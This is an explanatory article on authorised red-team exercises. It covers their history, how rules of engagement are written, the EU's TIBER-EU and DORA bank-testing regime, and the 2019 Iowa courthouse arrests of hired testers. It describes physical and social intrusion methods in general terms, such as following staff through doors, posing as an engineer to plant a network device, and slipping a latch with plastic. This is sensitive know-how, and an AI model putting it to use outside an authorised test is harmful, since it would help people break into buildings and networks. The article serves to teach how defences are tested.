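# Red-team exercises and physical security testing: how authorised attacks are scoped and what they show about a defence

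## What is a red-team exercise?

A red-team exercise is an attack that an organisation authorises on itself to find out whether its defences work. Suppose a firm hires a few strangers to try to reach its server room within three weeks, with a contract but no keys. The head of security, a lawyer and one director know about the exercise, but the receptionist, the guards and the people who watch the computer network for intruders do not. If the strangers reach the servers, the firm learns which route they took, who saw them on the way and what those people did about it. If a guard turns them back at the loading bay, the firm learns that its defences stopped that attempt, but they might have failed on another day or at another door.

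The strangers are the *red team*, who play the adversary. The glossary entry *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines a red team as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack". Its members can be employees or hired outsiders. The receptionist, the guards and the network staff are the *blue team*, the defenders whose detection and response the exercise tests. Outside such exercises, NIST also records "blue team" as a term for specialists who examine a customer's network openly and recommend repairs.

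The three employees who know about the exercise are the *control team*, which can stop it at any moment. Many people call it the white team. The University at Albany's *Glossary of Common Red Teaming Terms* (2019) defines the white team as the coordinators of the activity, and NIST describes a neutral group that referees it. A large military exercise can have neutral referees, but a firm usually has to choose its control team from its own staff, because someone with authority there must be able to tell an alarmed guard that the intruder is working for the firm.

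When nobody warns the defenders, the exercise is a *no-notice test*. Secrecy matters because a guard who expects an intruder will check badges more carefully than usual. However, it also creates a risk that the defenders may respond as they would to a real attack.

The firm also has to decide what kind of attacker the red team will imitate. A *threat model* is a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill, tools and time they have. The server room might attract a teenager on a dare, a burglar hired by a competitor, or a technician who lost his job last month and still has a working badge. A better lock would keep out the teenager but not the technician. Without a threat model, the red team will imitate whichever attacker it is good at imitating, and the firm will not know which of its concerns the result applies to.

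### Four ways to check a defence

A red-team exercise starts from an attacker and a goal, which distinguishes it from the older security checks that most organisations still rely on. An *audit* compares what people do with a set of written rules. A *vulnerability scan* searches, mostly with software, for flaws already catalogued. In a *penetration test*, testers look for exploitable weaknesses in a named set of targets and try them out, usually without hiding from the defenders.

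| Check | Question it answers | What the firm with the server room would get |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Do people follow the rules? | A finding that reception keeps a visitor log and that the server-room door has a badge reader, as the policy requires |
| Vulnerability scan | Which known flaws are present? | A list of computers that run software with published flaws |
| Penetration test | Which flaws can an attacker exploit? | Proof that two of those flaws open a file server, and that a cheap tool opens the rear door |
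| Red-team exercise | Would this attacker reach this goal, and would anyone notice? | An account of each attempt on the server room, with the moment at which each defender noticed, or didn't |

The firm could do well on the first three checks and badly on the last. Even if reception keeps its log, the software is up to date and the rear door has a new lock, a man with a ladder and a plausible work order could still get in because nobody phones to ask who sent him. News accounts such as WTOP (2026) therefore tend to rank red teams above "basic vulnerability scans" and checklist audits, treating them as the only realistic test.

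A red team needs only one route to its goal, and once it has found one it has little reason to look for others, so a scan or a penetration test covers more ground. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a paper that reviews the older practice before turning to AI, describes penetration testers as actively hunting for weaknesses in a computer system, and red-teamers as first modelling an adversary and then looking at the weaknesses from that adversary's point of view. NIST notes that customers often bring in the kind of blue team that works openly first, so that their networks are as secure as possible before a red team attacks. This order also avoids paying skilled people to find problems, such as an unlocked door, that a caretaker with a checklist would have found.

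### Why intruders mix their methods

A technical attack exploits computers and networks. A physical attack gets past doors, fences, locks and cameras. A social attack deceives people, for example with a fake email, a false name at the front desk, or a phone call from someone who claims to work in IT.

Micah Zenko interviewed more than 200 people for a book on red teams. At its launch, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team* event, he described how physical testers get into buildings. They enter through the door where smokers stand, or say that they have a job interview or a parcel to deliver. Zenko said they "never fail", but this claim should be treated with some caution because his evidence came largely from professional testers, and he told the same audience that in the private sector "consultants only tell stories of success". Whatever the true success rate, the methods are instructive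 because each combines physical entry with social engineering. The smokers' door has a good lock, but the tester gets in because someone politely holds it open.

Longer chains work the same way. The team learns from a job advertisement which brand of equipment the firm uses. A caller claiming to represent the manufacturer tells reception to expect an engineer on Tuesday. The engineer arrives, asks for a quiet room, and plugs a small device into a network socket behind the table. The device is now inside a network that the firm has spent a great deal to protect from outsiders. Different people watch the lobby and the network, so no single defender sees much that is odd.

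An intruder can ignore the way a firm divides its security between departments, so a test confined to one department can find no weakness in a defence that a real attacker would bypass. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), testers moved from isolated penetration tests towards assessments that also covered buildings and people in the years after the attacks of September 2001.

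### Where the practice came from

The colours in "red team" and "blue team" come from war games, though historians of the term disagree about which ones. Majumdar and colleagues trace them to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) traces the red to the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy in American Cold War games. Both accounts could be right, because the colour convention may well be Prussian even though the phrase "red team" is American. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* dates the phrase's formal use by the US military to the 1960s, for teams that modelled Soviet behaviour against a blue team representing the United States.

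Armies tested defences with mock attacks before they called this red teaming. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, describes one example. In 1945 the British captured a German air-defence command in Denmark intact, and that summer they flew a full-scale mock raid against it to find out whether their wartime radio and radar countermeasures had worked. No German fighters took part, and many of the operators were inexperienced because nobody had attacked that part of the system during the war. The British still learned a good deal by testing real equipment under somewhat artificial conditions, and most exercises since have involved a similar compromise.

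The US Navy applied the idea to physical security in 1984. Vice Admiral James Lyons thought the Navy was complacent about terrorism, so he had Richard Marcinko, the former commander of the commando unit SEAL Team Six, form a group of fourteen to stage attacks on naval bases. Marcinko named it Red Cell. At the New London submarine base in 1985, its members flew a Soviet flag on a small boat and got close enough to photograph the dry docks. They also planted dummy explosives in a submarine's control room. Later that year, at Point Mugu in California, they left a stolen weapons carrier loaded with dummy bombs next to Air Force One. Much of this account comes from Marcinko's own memoir, so some details may be unreliable.

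Red Cell also shows what can happen when a red team answers to one patron and almost no one else. In March 1986 it ran an exercise at a weapons station in Seal Beach, California, after briefing the security staff. Its members took the base's civilian security chief from his home in the early hours and held him in a motel room for about thirty hours. He sued the government, alleging that the team had beaten him and ducked his head in water. The abduction might have shown that an attacker could reach the man who ran the base's security, but the Navy learned nothing about its defences from what followed in the motel room. Later exercises limit what a red team may do through written terms called *rules of engagement*.

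### Eligible Receiver 97

Majumdar and colleagues credit the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, with pioneering computer red teams in the 1980s to assess the security of classified systems. The Pentagon first ran a large-scale test of its response to an attack on information infrastructure from 9 to 13 June 1997. The test was part of Eligible Receiver, an existing series directed by the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1* briefing lists "No-Notice" crisis planning among the aims. The attackers were about thirty computer specialists from the NSA. Senior defence officials had authorised the attack, but much of the department knew nothing about it, according to the website Hack Curio.

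According to *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018), a reconstruction from declassified papers, the NSA team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces who wanted to push Washington into changing its policies. The team could use only laptops from local shops and software from the internet, and could target only unclassified government systems, the Los Angeles Times reported in *In Theory, Reality, U.S. Open to Cyber-Attack*. These limits made success more informative, because a hostile state could presumably do at least as well as people with shop-bought laptops. If the team had failed, the Pentagon could have concluded little about what a hostile state could do.

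*Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, a set of slides from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes both a simulated attack and a real one. The attack on power grids and the 911 emergency telephone system was simulated, based on weaknesses the planners had assessed and on knowledge from public sources. The attack on defence computers was real. The red team broke into many systems, changed and removed data, denied service and interrupted email. The Los Angeles Times reported instead that the team had secretly penetrated the computers that control electrical grids in Los Angeles, Washington and other cities. The slides seem to be the better evidence, because they come from the staff behind the exercise and because breaking into a power company would seem to conflict with a rule that confined the team to government systems.

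Martelle found signs of a third phase that earlier accounts had missed. The scenario included a hijacked ship, four civilian hostages, and attacks on satellite-tracking sites in Guam and Hawaii. The National Security Archive, which published his study, says these physical assaults built on intelligence from the red team's network intrusions. The planners therefore expected an enemy to combine network intrusions with physical attacks.

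The Joint Staff concluded that the department had little ability to detect or assess such attacks and no structure for coordinating its defence. Keith Abernethy, who chose the red team's targets, later said that his side had used only about 30% of what it could have played, though this is the winning side's own account. In February 1998, within eight months of the exercise, intruders broke into Defense Department computers through a well-known flaw in the Solaris operating system. Officials considered whether the intrusions were preparation for a strategic attack connected with operations in the Gulf. The FBI served warrants on two sixteen-year-olds in California. The Joint Staff judged that the episode, code-named Solar Sunrise, had confirmed the findings of the exercise, which also suggested that the department had repaired little since then. In December 1998 the department set up its first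 joint command for defending its networks, a forerunner of today's US Cyber Command.

### Into business, AI and the meeting room

The commercial security industry adopted the practice over the same years. Majumdar and colleagues describe the "tiger teams" of the 1990s, experts whom organisations hired to test their defences, and say the practice spread more widely after 2001. It did not become routine everywhere. Zenko put the price of hiring people to break into a company's networks at perhaps $20,000, and thought this cost mattered less than the damage to morale when outsiders prove the staff wrong.

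Red-teaming was later extended to AI. In *AI red-teaming*, people attack an AI model or a system built on one to find harmful or insecure behaviour, and the practice differs considerably from earlier red-teaming. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested that red teams would be useful for AI technologies in general. Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON had hosted what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then.

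The term has also come to include red teams that attack nothing. The Defense Science Board counted three kinds of group as red teams: those that play an adversary, those that act as devil's advocates, and boards that offer a leader independent judgment. Its example of a devil's advocate was a commission on missile threats that Donald Rumsfeld chaired in 1998. The commission looked at the same data as the intelligence agencies, worked out other paths that an adversary might take, and reached different conclusions about the threat. NDU Press (2017), in a review of Zenko's book, notes that he uses the term more broadly than is normal, but the broad sense has official standing. In a 2016 doctrine note, which the Federation of American Scientists described in *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*, the Joint Chiefs asked red teams to challenge assumptions and reduce groupthink. An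 organisation that says it has "red-teamed" a plan or a product may therefore mean that it staged covert break-ins or that it had people question the plan or product critically.

An afternoon's exercise can be useful. Zenko watched New York's police prepare for the city's marathon by gathering forty or fifty officials in a room and presenting them with invented emergencies, such as a drone carrying a package over the Verrazzano-Narrows Bridge or a hundred runners collapsing at mile 16. Officers who had guarded the race for years learned during the exercise that the organisers could divert it at any point and had alternative finish lines ready.

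## What do the rules of engagement settle before an attack starts?

The rules of engagement record what a red team may and may not do. NIST's glossary entry *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* defines them as "detailed guidelines and constraints" that the parties agree before a security test begins, and that give the testers authority to carry out defined activities "without the need for additional permissions". The definition comes from NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), which distinguishes the rules from an ordinary test plan. Both set boundaries, but the rules also cover acts that the organisation's policies normally prohibit, such as breaking into its computers.

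The rules of engagement have to both give the testers permission and set limits on what they do. Without permission in advance, the testers would have to phone a director before picking each lock, and a director who approves every step soon starts to steer the attack. The limits are needed so that testers don't have to decide for themselves, in the middle of a break-in, how far to go. The Navy's Red Cell did roughly that when it held a security chief in a motel room.

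The rules of engagement set limits that protect the organisation from a crashed system or a leaked file. They also give the testers permission for the attack, which protects them by showing that management understood what they were going to do and agreed to it.

### The clauses, and what goes wrong without them

The *objective* comes first because the other clauses depend on it. "Test the security of the building" is too vague, because a team that wanders around the lobby for an hour can claim success and the head of security can reply that the lobby doesn't matter. An objective such as "Reach the server room and photograph the label on the third rack" leaves much less room for dispute.

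The rules also set the *targets and exclusions*. Scarfone and colleagues recommend one list of the computers that testers may attack and another of those they must leave alone, preferably identified by name as well as by network address. They call the second the "exclude list" and give the example of a payroll database that a firm considers too important to risk. A building needs the same two lists, floor by floor. Firms share buildings and keep their data on other companies' machines, so without the lists testers can easily attack someone who never agreed to a test. If the targets include another company's network, its owner usually has to consent in writing too.

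The clause on *methods* separates permitted acts from forbidden ones, and it often fails because it is too vague. Scarfone and colleagues want prohibitions written "in a way that leaves no room for interpretation". If the testers will be cracking passwords, the plan should include how they will obtain them. A numerical limit often makes a rule clearer. Praetorian's *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing*, a security firm's terms for its own service, limit one kind of password guessing to one attempt per account per hour. If the rule were only to guess "carefully", the testers might lock staff out of their accounts by guessing too many times.

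The rules set *dates and hours* for the test that avoid times when an accident would do the most harm. Evenings are often better than peak business hours, and a software upgrade is a bad time for any test. The rules also set when the permission expires. Without an end date, a tester who comes back six months later to try another door could argue that the rules still cover him.

The organisation then has to decide who will know about the test. If too many people know, staff will be more careful than usual. Scarfone and colleagues note that administrators sometimes tighten their settings before an announced test and return them to normal afterwards. But if too few people know, there may be nobody available to vouch for a tester whom a guard has caught. The clause should name individuals, because a term such as "IT management" may cover many people.

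Those people usually include the *contacts*, who need deputies and phones that someone will answer during the test. For a physical test, each tester also carries a *letter of authorisation*, which names the client and the people who can confirm the test. The NIST guide describes it as a form with signatures and contact details, to show to police or guards who ask questions. A tester caught without it can only give his word that the test is authorised. A burglar could forge the letter, so a careful guard will call a number from the company directory instead of the one on the letter. In Iowa in 2019, a sheriff arrested two testers even though they were carrying letters of authorisation.

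The *stopping conditions* state which events halt the test and who can halt or restart it. It is hard to decide on the spot what to do if testers inside the network find traces of a real intruder. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that the testers report the traces immediately and stay away from the affected systems while the organisation responds. Without such a rule, the testers may damage the evidence. The intruder may also go undisturbed for days, because everyone who knows about the test assumes that the traces belong to the red team.

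The organisation must be able to tell the test from a real attack. The testers list in advance the machines they will attack from, and they log every command with the time, the tester's name and the target. In an open test, the defenders can have the list and may set their alarms to ignore those machines. In a no-notice test, the control team keeps the list and checks it when the defenders raise an alarm. If the attacking machine is on the list, the control team lets the defenders carry on but makes sure nobody reports a breach to an outside body. If it isn't, the attack is probably real. An organisation without a list has to ring the testers and wait for an answer, possibly during the first hour of a real attack.

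Successful testers end up holding sensitive material, such as passwords, staff emails and photographs of locks. A clause on *personal data and evidence* therefore states what they may collect, where they store it, how they send it and when they destroy it. The guide also advises against leaving laptops in unlocked cars. The findings need as much care as the data, because a list of a firm's weaknesses would help a real attacker. Some organisations bar outside testers from accessing any test data after they deliver the final report.

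*Clean-up* covers what testers leave behind, such as a device behind a table, a copied badge or an account they created. If nobody keeps a list, a real attacker may find one of these and use it, or the defenders may find one a year later and spend a week investigating it.

The final clause covers what the report will contain, who will read it and what updates the testers will give before it. For example, if the testers gain administrator rights on a critical system, they should tell the named contact at once, because someone else could do the same that night. The leader of the test team and a senior manager then sign the rules. After that, the testers need specific permission to depart from them, normally in writing.

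### How a regulator does it

Most organisations negotiate these clauses in private, but for large European banks the law supplies many of them. In May 2018 the European Central Bank (ECB) published TIBER-EU, a common method for red-team tests of financial firms that it had developed with the EU's national central banks. The method was voluntary unless a national authority required it. Since January 2025 an EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has made such tests compulsory for the firms that the authorities select. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which closely follows TIBER-EU and came into force that July, sets out the details. The ECB's *TIBER-EU framework* (2025) now serves as a practical handbook. As the ECB (2025) notes in a guide for banks, only DORA and the regulation are legally binding, and they take precedence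 over the handbook.

The duty applies to banks whose failure would threaten the financial system, and to other large firms, such as payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. An authority can exempt a firm whose risks don't justify a test.

A test starts when the authority notifies the bank. The bank appoints the leader of its control team and then the team itself, which the authority has to approve. The European Commission wants this team to be as small as possible, senior, and able to reach the board. The team must consult the authority's test managers before telling any defender about the test, and where possible everyone refers to the test by a code name. The ECB adds that the control team should have trusted members at the top of the chain through which staff report incidents, so that an alarm reaches someone who knows about the test before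 it reaches the police. The bank and the authority must both approve the plan of attack.

Within six months of the notification, the bank submits a scope document approved by its board. In it, the bank lists every critical or important function, such as processing payments, and justifies any omission from the test to its regulator, whereas a private client can put a system on the exclude list without explaining why. For each computer system behind a chosen function, the bank also proposes *flags*, the objectives that the testers will try to reach, such as reading customer records or altering a payment. The ECB suggests a maximum of ten functions as a rule of thumb and doesn't expect the testers to attack all of them.

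An outside intelligence firm then spends about four weeks studying who might attack this bank, and how. It looks for staff passwords, web addresses that resemble the bank's own, information on sale in criminal markets and, where relevant, ways into the buildings. The leader of the control team selects at least three scenarios from the firm's proposals, only one of which may depart from known threats. The red team therefore doesn't write the threat model, but it has some influence because the leader must consider its opinion of which scenarios are feasible.

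The testers turn the scenarios into a detailed plan that includes the methods they may not use and the ethical limits on deceiving staff. The active phase then runs on the bank's live systems for at least twelve weeks, with a progress report at least once a week. The European Commission forbids testers to modify data in an uncontrolled way or to interrupt critical functions intentionally. Without authorisation, they also may not destroy equipment, add out-of-scope systems or disclose results. The ECB also bans blackmail, threats and bribes. It permits physical break-ins, for instance to plant a device, if the bank has formally consented.

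If a defender notices the attack, the control team proposes a way to continue the test while keeping it secret. The team's leader can suspend the test if there is a serious risk of damage or disruption. As a last resort, and with the authority's approval, testers and defenders can complete the rest of the test together, which the regulation calls *purple teaming*. This time counts towards the twelve-week minimum for active testing, so a bank that reports twelve weeks may have faced a shorter period of covert attack.

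### Leg-ups

Sometimes the red team gets stuck. It may have spent five weeks sending fake emails that nobody opened, with seven weeks left and most of the bank's network still untested. The control team can then give it a *leg-up*, which is information or access that lets the testers continue from the next stage, such as an ordinary employee's login. The European Commission allows leg-ups when the testers cannot advance on their own and no reasonable alternative exists. The plan sets out the likely leg-ups in advance, with deadlines, so that the control team can prepare them without arousing suspicion.

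The ECB justifies leg-ups by comparing testers with real attackers, who may have months to prepare and ignore the law. For example, a criminal could bribe a network engineer to describe the internal systems. Testers can't do that, so the bank tells them some of what the engineer would have revealed. The ECB applies a similar standard to information the bank hands over in advance, namely that an advanced attacker with more time and fewer scruples could have obtained it.

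One objection to leg-ups is that they can hide a real success by the defence. The ECB acknowledges that testers may be stuck because the bank's defences are good. It would be misleading to help them past the defence that stopped them and then report only that they reached the payment system. The testers' report therefore has to list every leg-up, along with the flags they reached and the ones they missed. If they reached the payment system using a login they were given, that is evidence about the defences behind the login. It is little evidence of how hard a login is to steal, although the five weeks of unopened emails are some. With that record, leg-ups seem clearly worthwhile, because without them the testers could spend all twelve weeks trying to get in.

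### The replay

When the active phase ends, the leader of the control team tells the defenders that a test took place. The testers write a report, and the defenders respond with their own, which lists what they detected at each step of the attack and the log entries that show it. Both sides then replay the test move by move. The ECB suggests that they also discuss what the testers could have achieved with more time and resources. A purple-teaming exercise follows, in which both sides can try attacks they had no chance to test earlier.

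The ECB would prefer the testers to wait until after these sessions to clean up, presumably because the defenders learn more from traces that are still in place. The clean-up includes removing hidden access routes and hostile software. It also includes instructions for restoring backups, because restoring one made during the test could bring back the testers' software a year later.

| Step | Time limit in the regulation |
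|---|---|
| Project plan, code name and control team leader's contact details | 3 months from notification |
| Scope document | 6 months from notification |
| Active testing | At least 12 weeks |
| Red team's report | 4 weeks after active testing ends |
| Blue team's report, replay and purple teaming | 10 weeks after active testing ends |
| Summary of findings and plan for repairs | 8 weeks after the authority confirms that both reports are complete |

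A bank that used every deadline in full and tested for the minimum period would need about fourteen months, not counting the time the authority takes to read the documents. At the end it receives an attestation, which must state the dates of the test, the functions in scope, the length of the active phase and the documents the authority examined, among other things. It doesn't have to state whether the testers reached their flags. A bank can therefore hold an attestation for a test in which its defences failed badly, provided it ran the test properly and planned the repairs.

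### Rules for a small records office

Suppose a county records office rents the third floor of a building and half of the second, and an accountant rents the rest of the second. The office keeps wills, land deeds and adoption files. The county archivist wants to know whether a private investigator with no inside help could reach the adoption files, so she hires a testing firm and they agree on the following rules.

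1. *Objective.* Reach the strongroom on the third floor and photograph the red card on shelf 14.
2. *Places.* The testers may enter the office's own rooms, and the shared stairs and lift, for which the landlord has given written consent. They may not enter any other tenant's rooms.
3. *Methods.* The testers may give false names, follow staff through doors and pick the office's own locks. They may not break anything, threaten or bribe anyone, or pose as police or fire crew.
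4. *Time.* 2 to 20 March, between 07:00 and 22:00.
5. *Secrecy.* Only the archivist, her deputy and the county solicitor know about the test.
6. *Contacts.* The archivist or her deputy answers the phone whenever testers are on site. The testers text them on entering and on leaving, so that they can recognise a real intruder. Each tester carries a letter of authorisation.
7. *Stopping.* The testers stop if anyone is in danger, if the police arrive, if either contact tells them to, or if they find signs of a real break-in.
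8. *Records.* The testers should avoid unnecessary access to sensitive records.
9. *Afterwards.* The testers remove any devices they have left, deliver a report by 3 April and then delete their photographs.

On the second evening, a tester on the stairs finds the accountant's door unlocked. Through the gap she can see another door, which seems to lead into the records office. A private investigator would probably walk in, but rule 2 forbids it. Phoning the archivist wouldn't help, because she can't give permission for the accountant's rooms. The tester can report the open door and the possible route to the records office. If the archivist thinks the route is important, she can ask the accountant for written consent and extend the test.

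A week later another tester reaches the strongroom and photographs the red card. He then notices an adoption file lying open on a table and photographs a page of it, because it will make the report more persuasive. Under rule 8 it is hard to tell whether he has done anything wrong. He could claim that the photograph was necessary to show how exposed the files were, and the archivist could reply that the card had already shown it. The rule defines neither "unnecessary" nor "sensitive", and the family in the file never agreed to any of this. A better version would be:

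> The testers may read the labels on shelves and boxes. They may not open, photograph, copy or remove any record except the ten dummy files with a green dot on the cover. If they find a real record lying open, they leave it where it is and tell the archivist the same day.

The photograph is clearly a breach under this version. The dummy files also let the office test whether anyone would notice a file leaving the building, which it couldn't have done under a simple ban on touching records.

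On the last night, at 21:15, an alarm sounds as a tester opens the strongroom door. She stays behind the shelves to see what the guard will do. Rule 7 doesn't mention alarms, so she may stay until 22:00 unless the police arrive or one of the other conditions applies. She would have to treat a fire alarm as a danger and leave. Letting her stay for this alarm is probably right, because the archivist needs to know how the guard responds as well as whether the alarm works.

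However, the rules don't cover what happens if the alarm company calls the police. Officers who find someone hiding in a dark strongroom are unlikely to read the archivist's letter before they act. She could arrange for the company to ring her first, but one more person would then know about the test. She should also add a clause requiring testers to step into the open and identify themselves as soon as a guard enters the room.

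### What the restrictions cost

Each of these rules makes the test safer but less realistic. A real investigator wouldn't stop at ten, would have gone through the accountant's office, and might have offered a cleaner £500 for her key. If the testers fail, the archivist will find it hard to tell whether her locks or her rules stopped them.

Some restrictions limit what a test can show much more than others. The ban on breaking things has little effect once a tester is standing in the strongroom, because she doesn't have to burn the files to show that she could have. The ban on bribery has a larger effect, because it removes the dishonest cleaner from the test. The archivist can partly make up for this with a leg-up, by giving the testers a cleaner's key in the third week. This will show her what an intruder could do if a cleaner took a bribe, but not whether any of them would.

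The rules can also restrict what defenders do. Microsoft's *Rules of Engagement* for testing applications tell the application's owners to turn off automatic blocking, because it slows the tester down, and to make no changes until the test is over. These rules make sense in a penetration test, but in a red-team exercise, turning off blocking would disable part of the defence that the organisation wanted to measure.

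A test may lose the most value when it excludes whatever the organisation most needs to protect, even though that restriction looks prudent. An attacker is likely to want the payroll database for much the same reasons that the firm wants to protect it. The European Commission therefore requires testing on the live systems behind critical functions, and manages the danger in other ways. The testers need insurance and at least five references, and their team must include a manager with five years' experience and two others with at least two years each. A county records office can't afford that, so it will have to exclude some things and use dummy files for others. It can still write next to each rule which attacker the rule leaves out, for example "no bribery, so we have not tested a dishonest cleaner", and include that list with the result in the report.

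## Who can authorise a break-in?

Signed rules of engagement protect testers only if the person who signed them had the right to let the testers in. Entering a building without permission is trespass, and entering it to steal is generally burglary. Getting into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries. A tester who picks a lock or guesses a password is doing much the same thing, but it is lawful because someone entitled to consent has done so.

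Consent to a break-in covers only what the person giving it controls, which may differ from what they own. A tenant who rents an office normally decides who enters it during the lease, so the tenant, and as a rule not the landlord, can authorise testers to go in. The landlord keeps control of the stairs, the lifts, the roof and often the street door. A test of a fifth-floor office may therefore need signatures from both the tenant and the landlord. It also helps to check who owns the lock on the office door and who employs the lobby guard, because it could be the landlord in either case.

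The person who signs for the client must also have the authority to permit the test. A head of IT can presumably authorise an attack on the servers he runs, but that doesn't mean he can let testers pick the building's locks. Jennifer DeTrani, the general counsel of a security firm, warned in Above the Law, a website for lawyers, that IT and security officers may lack that authority. She advised testing firms to notify the building's owner in writing whenever someone else has ordered the test.

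Computers raise the same problem, because few firms now own all the machines they use. A firm that rents servers from Amazon or Microsoft controls what runs on them, but the provider owns the hardware, and other customers may share it. Both providers publish standing permission for customers to attack their own rented systems, with limits on methods such as flooding a server with traffic until it fails. A firm that only has accounts on someone else's software, such as a payroll website, can authorise much less. It may be able to let testers log in as its staff, but the company that runs the website has to give permission to attack it.

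### What computer-misuse law allows

The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database in return for money hadn't broken the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reasons. The Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to him. By the same logic, a tester who entered a system that the client had excluded would probably break the Act, even with good reasons.

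Many people, including some who probe AI systems, look for flaws without a contract and report what they find. Since May 2022 the Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors to decline cases against *good-faith security research*. It defines this as work done solely to test for, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, where the researcher uses the results mainly to make people or products safer. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet doesn't qualify. Courts don't have to accept the policy as a defence, states can still prosecute under their own computer-crime laws, and companies can still sue.

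The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 comes closer to specifying who can consent. Access is unauthorised if the person isn't entitled to control that kind of access and has no consent from anyone who is. The House of Lords read this strictly in 1999, in the case of an American Express employee who was allowed to open some customers' accounts and had opened others. It held that permission to see one set of data did not extend to similar data.

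British prosecutors must also show that the intruder knew the access was unauthorised. A tester who honestly relied on a signature from someone with no authority to approve the test therefore has an answer to the charge, though police may still question him. At the end of 2025, the Computer Misuse Act contained no specific defence for good-faith research without consent. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that December that the government was working on one.

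### The Dallas County Courthouse

In 2019 Iowa's Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, hired the Colorado security firm Coalfire to test its computers and buildings. It had hired Coalfire for similar work in 2015. The 2019 contract was worth $75,000 (Associated Press, 2019) and listed the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel as one of the buildings.

Coalfire's testers could pose as staff or contractors, follow employees through doors and enter restricted areas, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2020). The rules of engagement also permitted lockpicking. The testers could not subvert alarm systems, force doors open or enter areas that required protective equipment. *Men Arrested For Breaking Into Iowa Courthouse Were Hired to Conduct Security* (Security Today, 2019) reports that Coalfire asked whether to tell the local police in advance, and the courts' IT director,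 Mark Headlee, marked "no".

The fullest account of what happened next is *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (DeMercurio and Wynn, 2026), which the two testers filed in their lawsuit against the county. It gives only their side, but it follows police body-camera footage almost minute by minute.

Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn started with buildings in Des Moines, the state capital. They got into the Judicial Branch Building at night and left a business card, and an employee congratulated them the next morning. At the Polk County Courthouse they plugged a small device into the network. Shortly after midnight on 11 September they reached the courthouse in Adel and found a door that was not properly latched. They closed it to test the lock, then slid a notched plastic cutting board into the gap and released the latch, and an alarm went off.

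They stayed inside to see whether anyone would come. The alarms at three other buildings had failed to alert the police, they later told Higgins, an editor at the security news site Dark Reading, and Wynn hoped this one would give the client an easy success. This alarm did alert them, and the first officer arrived at about 12:31. Ten minutes later the two men came down the stairs with their hands raised and gave a deputy their driving licences and letter of authorisation.

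A sergeant phoned Andrew Shirley, one of the three court employees who had signed the letter, and Shirley confirmed the test. At 12:54 a deputy told DeMercurio and Wynn they could leave. The conversation had become friendly by then, and the two men stayed to answer more questions.

Two minutes later the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived. He told the men that the courthouse belonged to the county, not the courts. In less than 45 seconds he had asked a town police officer to take them in. The officer left without doing so, and at 1:04 the sheriff's deputies arrested the two men for burglary.

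At a hearing later that morning, a magistrate raised their bail from $5,000 to $50,000 each. She later said in an affidavit that nobody had told her who had hired them, and that she would have considered releasing them without bail if she had known. DeMercurio and Wynn say they spent about 20 hours in custody, while KrebsOnSecurity reports nearly 24. The site's $100,000 bail figure is the total for both men.

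### What each side thought it had agreed

Senators questioned the sheriff and the court administrators at a hearing on 4 October. The Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019) summarises the hearing, and the Associated Press (2019) reported the sharper remarks. Coalfire and its testers gave their own account in statements and interviews.

| | Did the contract allow this entry? | Could the courts permit it? |
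|---|---|---|
| The testers | Yes. They had discussed each building floor by floor in a two-hour call with the client | Yes. The courts had given them the address |
| Coalfire | Yes, though it accepted that the client had understood the scope differently | It had assumed so, and later admitted that it hadn't understood what the state owned and what the county owned |
| Court administrators | No. They expected no break-in from outside and no entry at night | Only in the areas that the courts control |
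| The sheriff | No. The men had used a tool on the door and, he said, tried to turn off the alarm | No. The building belonged to the county's taxpayers |
| Senators on the committee | Court staff had signed it without a lawyer checking it for errors | No. The courts neither owned nor guarded the building |

The administrators' first position was the weakest. A week after the arrest, the state still maintained that it had hired Coalfire to test electronic access to court records, not to force entry. But the contract it then released described a "physical penetration test" that "targets your facilities/buildings/locations", according to the Associated Press, and under it Coalfire planned to collect paper documents at the named buildings. By the hearing, the administrators accepted that the contract allowed lockpicking but said they had expected testers to use it on rooms that held data. Coalfire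 could hardly have guessed this, because the contract excluded some areas of the Judicial Branch Building but no areas of the county courthouses.

The administrators had a better case about the hours. One section of the rules of engagement set testing between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. Mountain time, although Iowa is in the Central time zone. Another allowed physical tests "during the day and evening". The administrators told the senators that the contract also required the courts to approve tests outside business hours, and that they knew of no such request. In their lawsuit, DeMercurio and Wynn read "day and evening" as 6 p.m. to 6 a.m., which would cover their entry but leave out the day. The county's lawyers somewhat weakened its position by admitting in court papers that the men had gone to the courthouse "on the evening of September 10-11".

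The ban on forcing doors seems easier to settle. The testers damaged nothing, and a contract that allows lockpicking can hardly forbid slipping a latch with a piece of plastic. But the deputies read the ban in a letter on the courthouse steps, and that letter didn't include the clause about lockpicking. Wynn offered to show them the longer document that did, which was on a laptop in his backpack, but nobody accepted.

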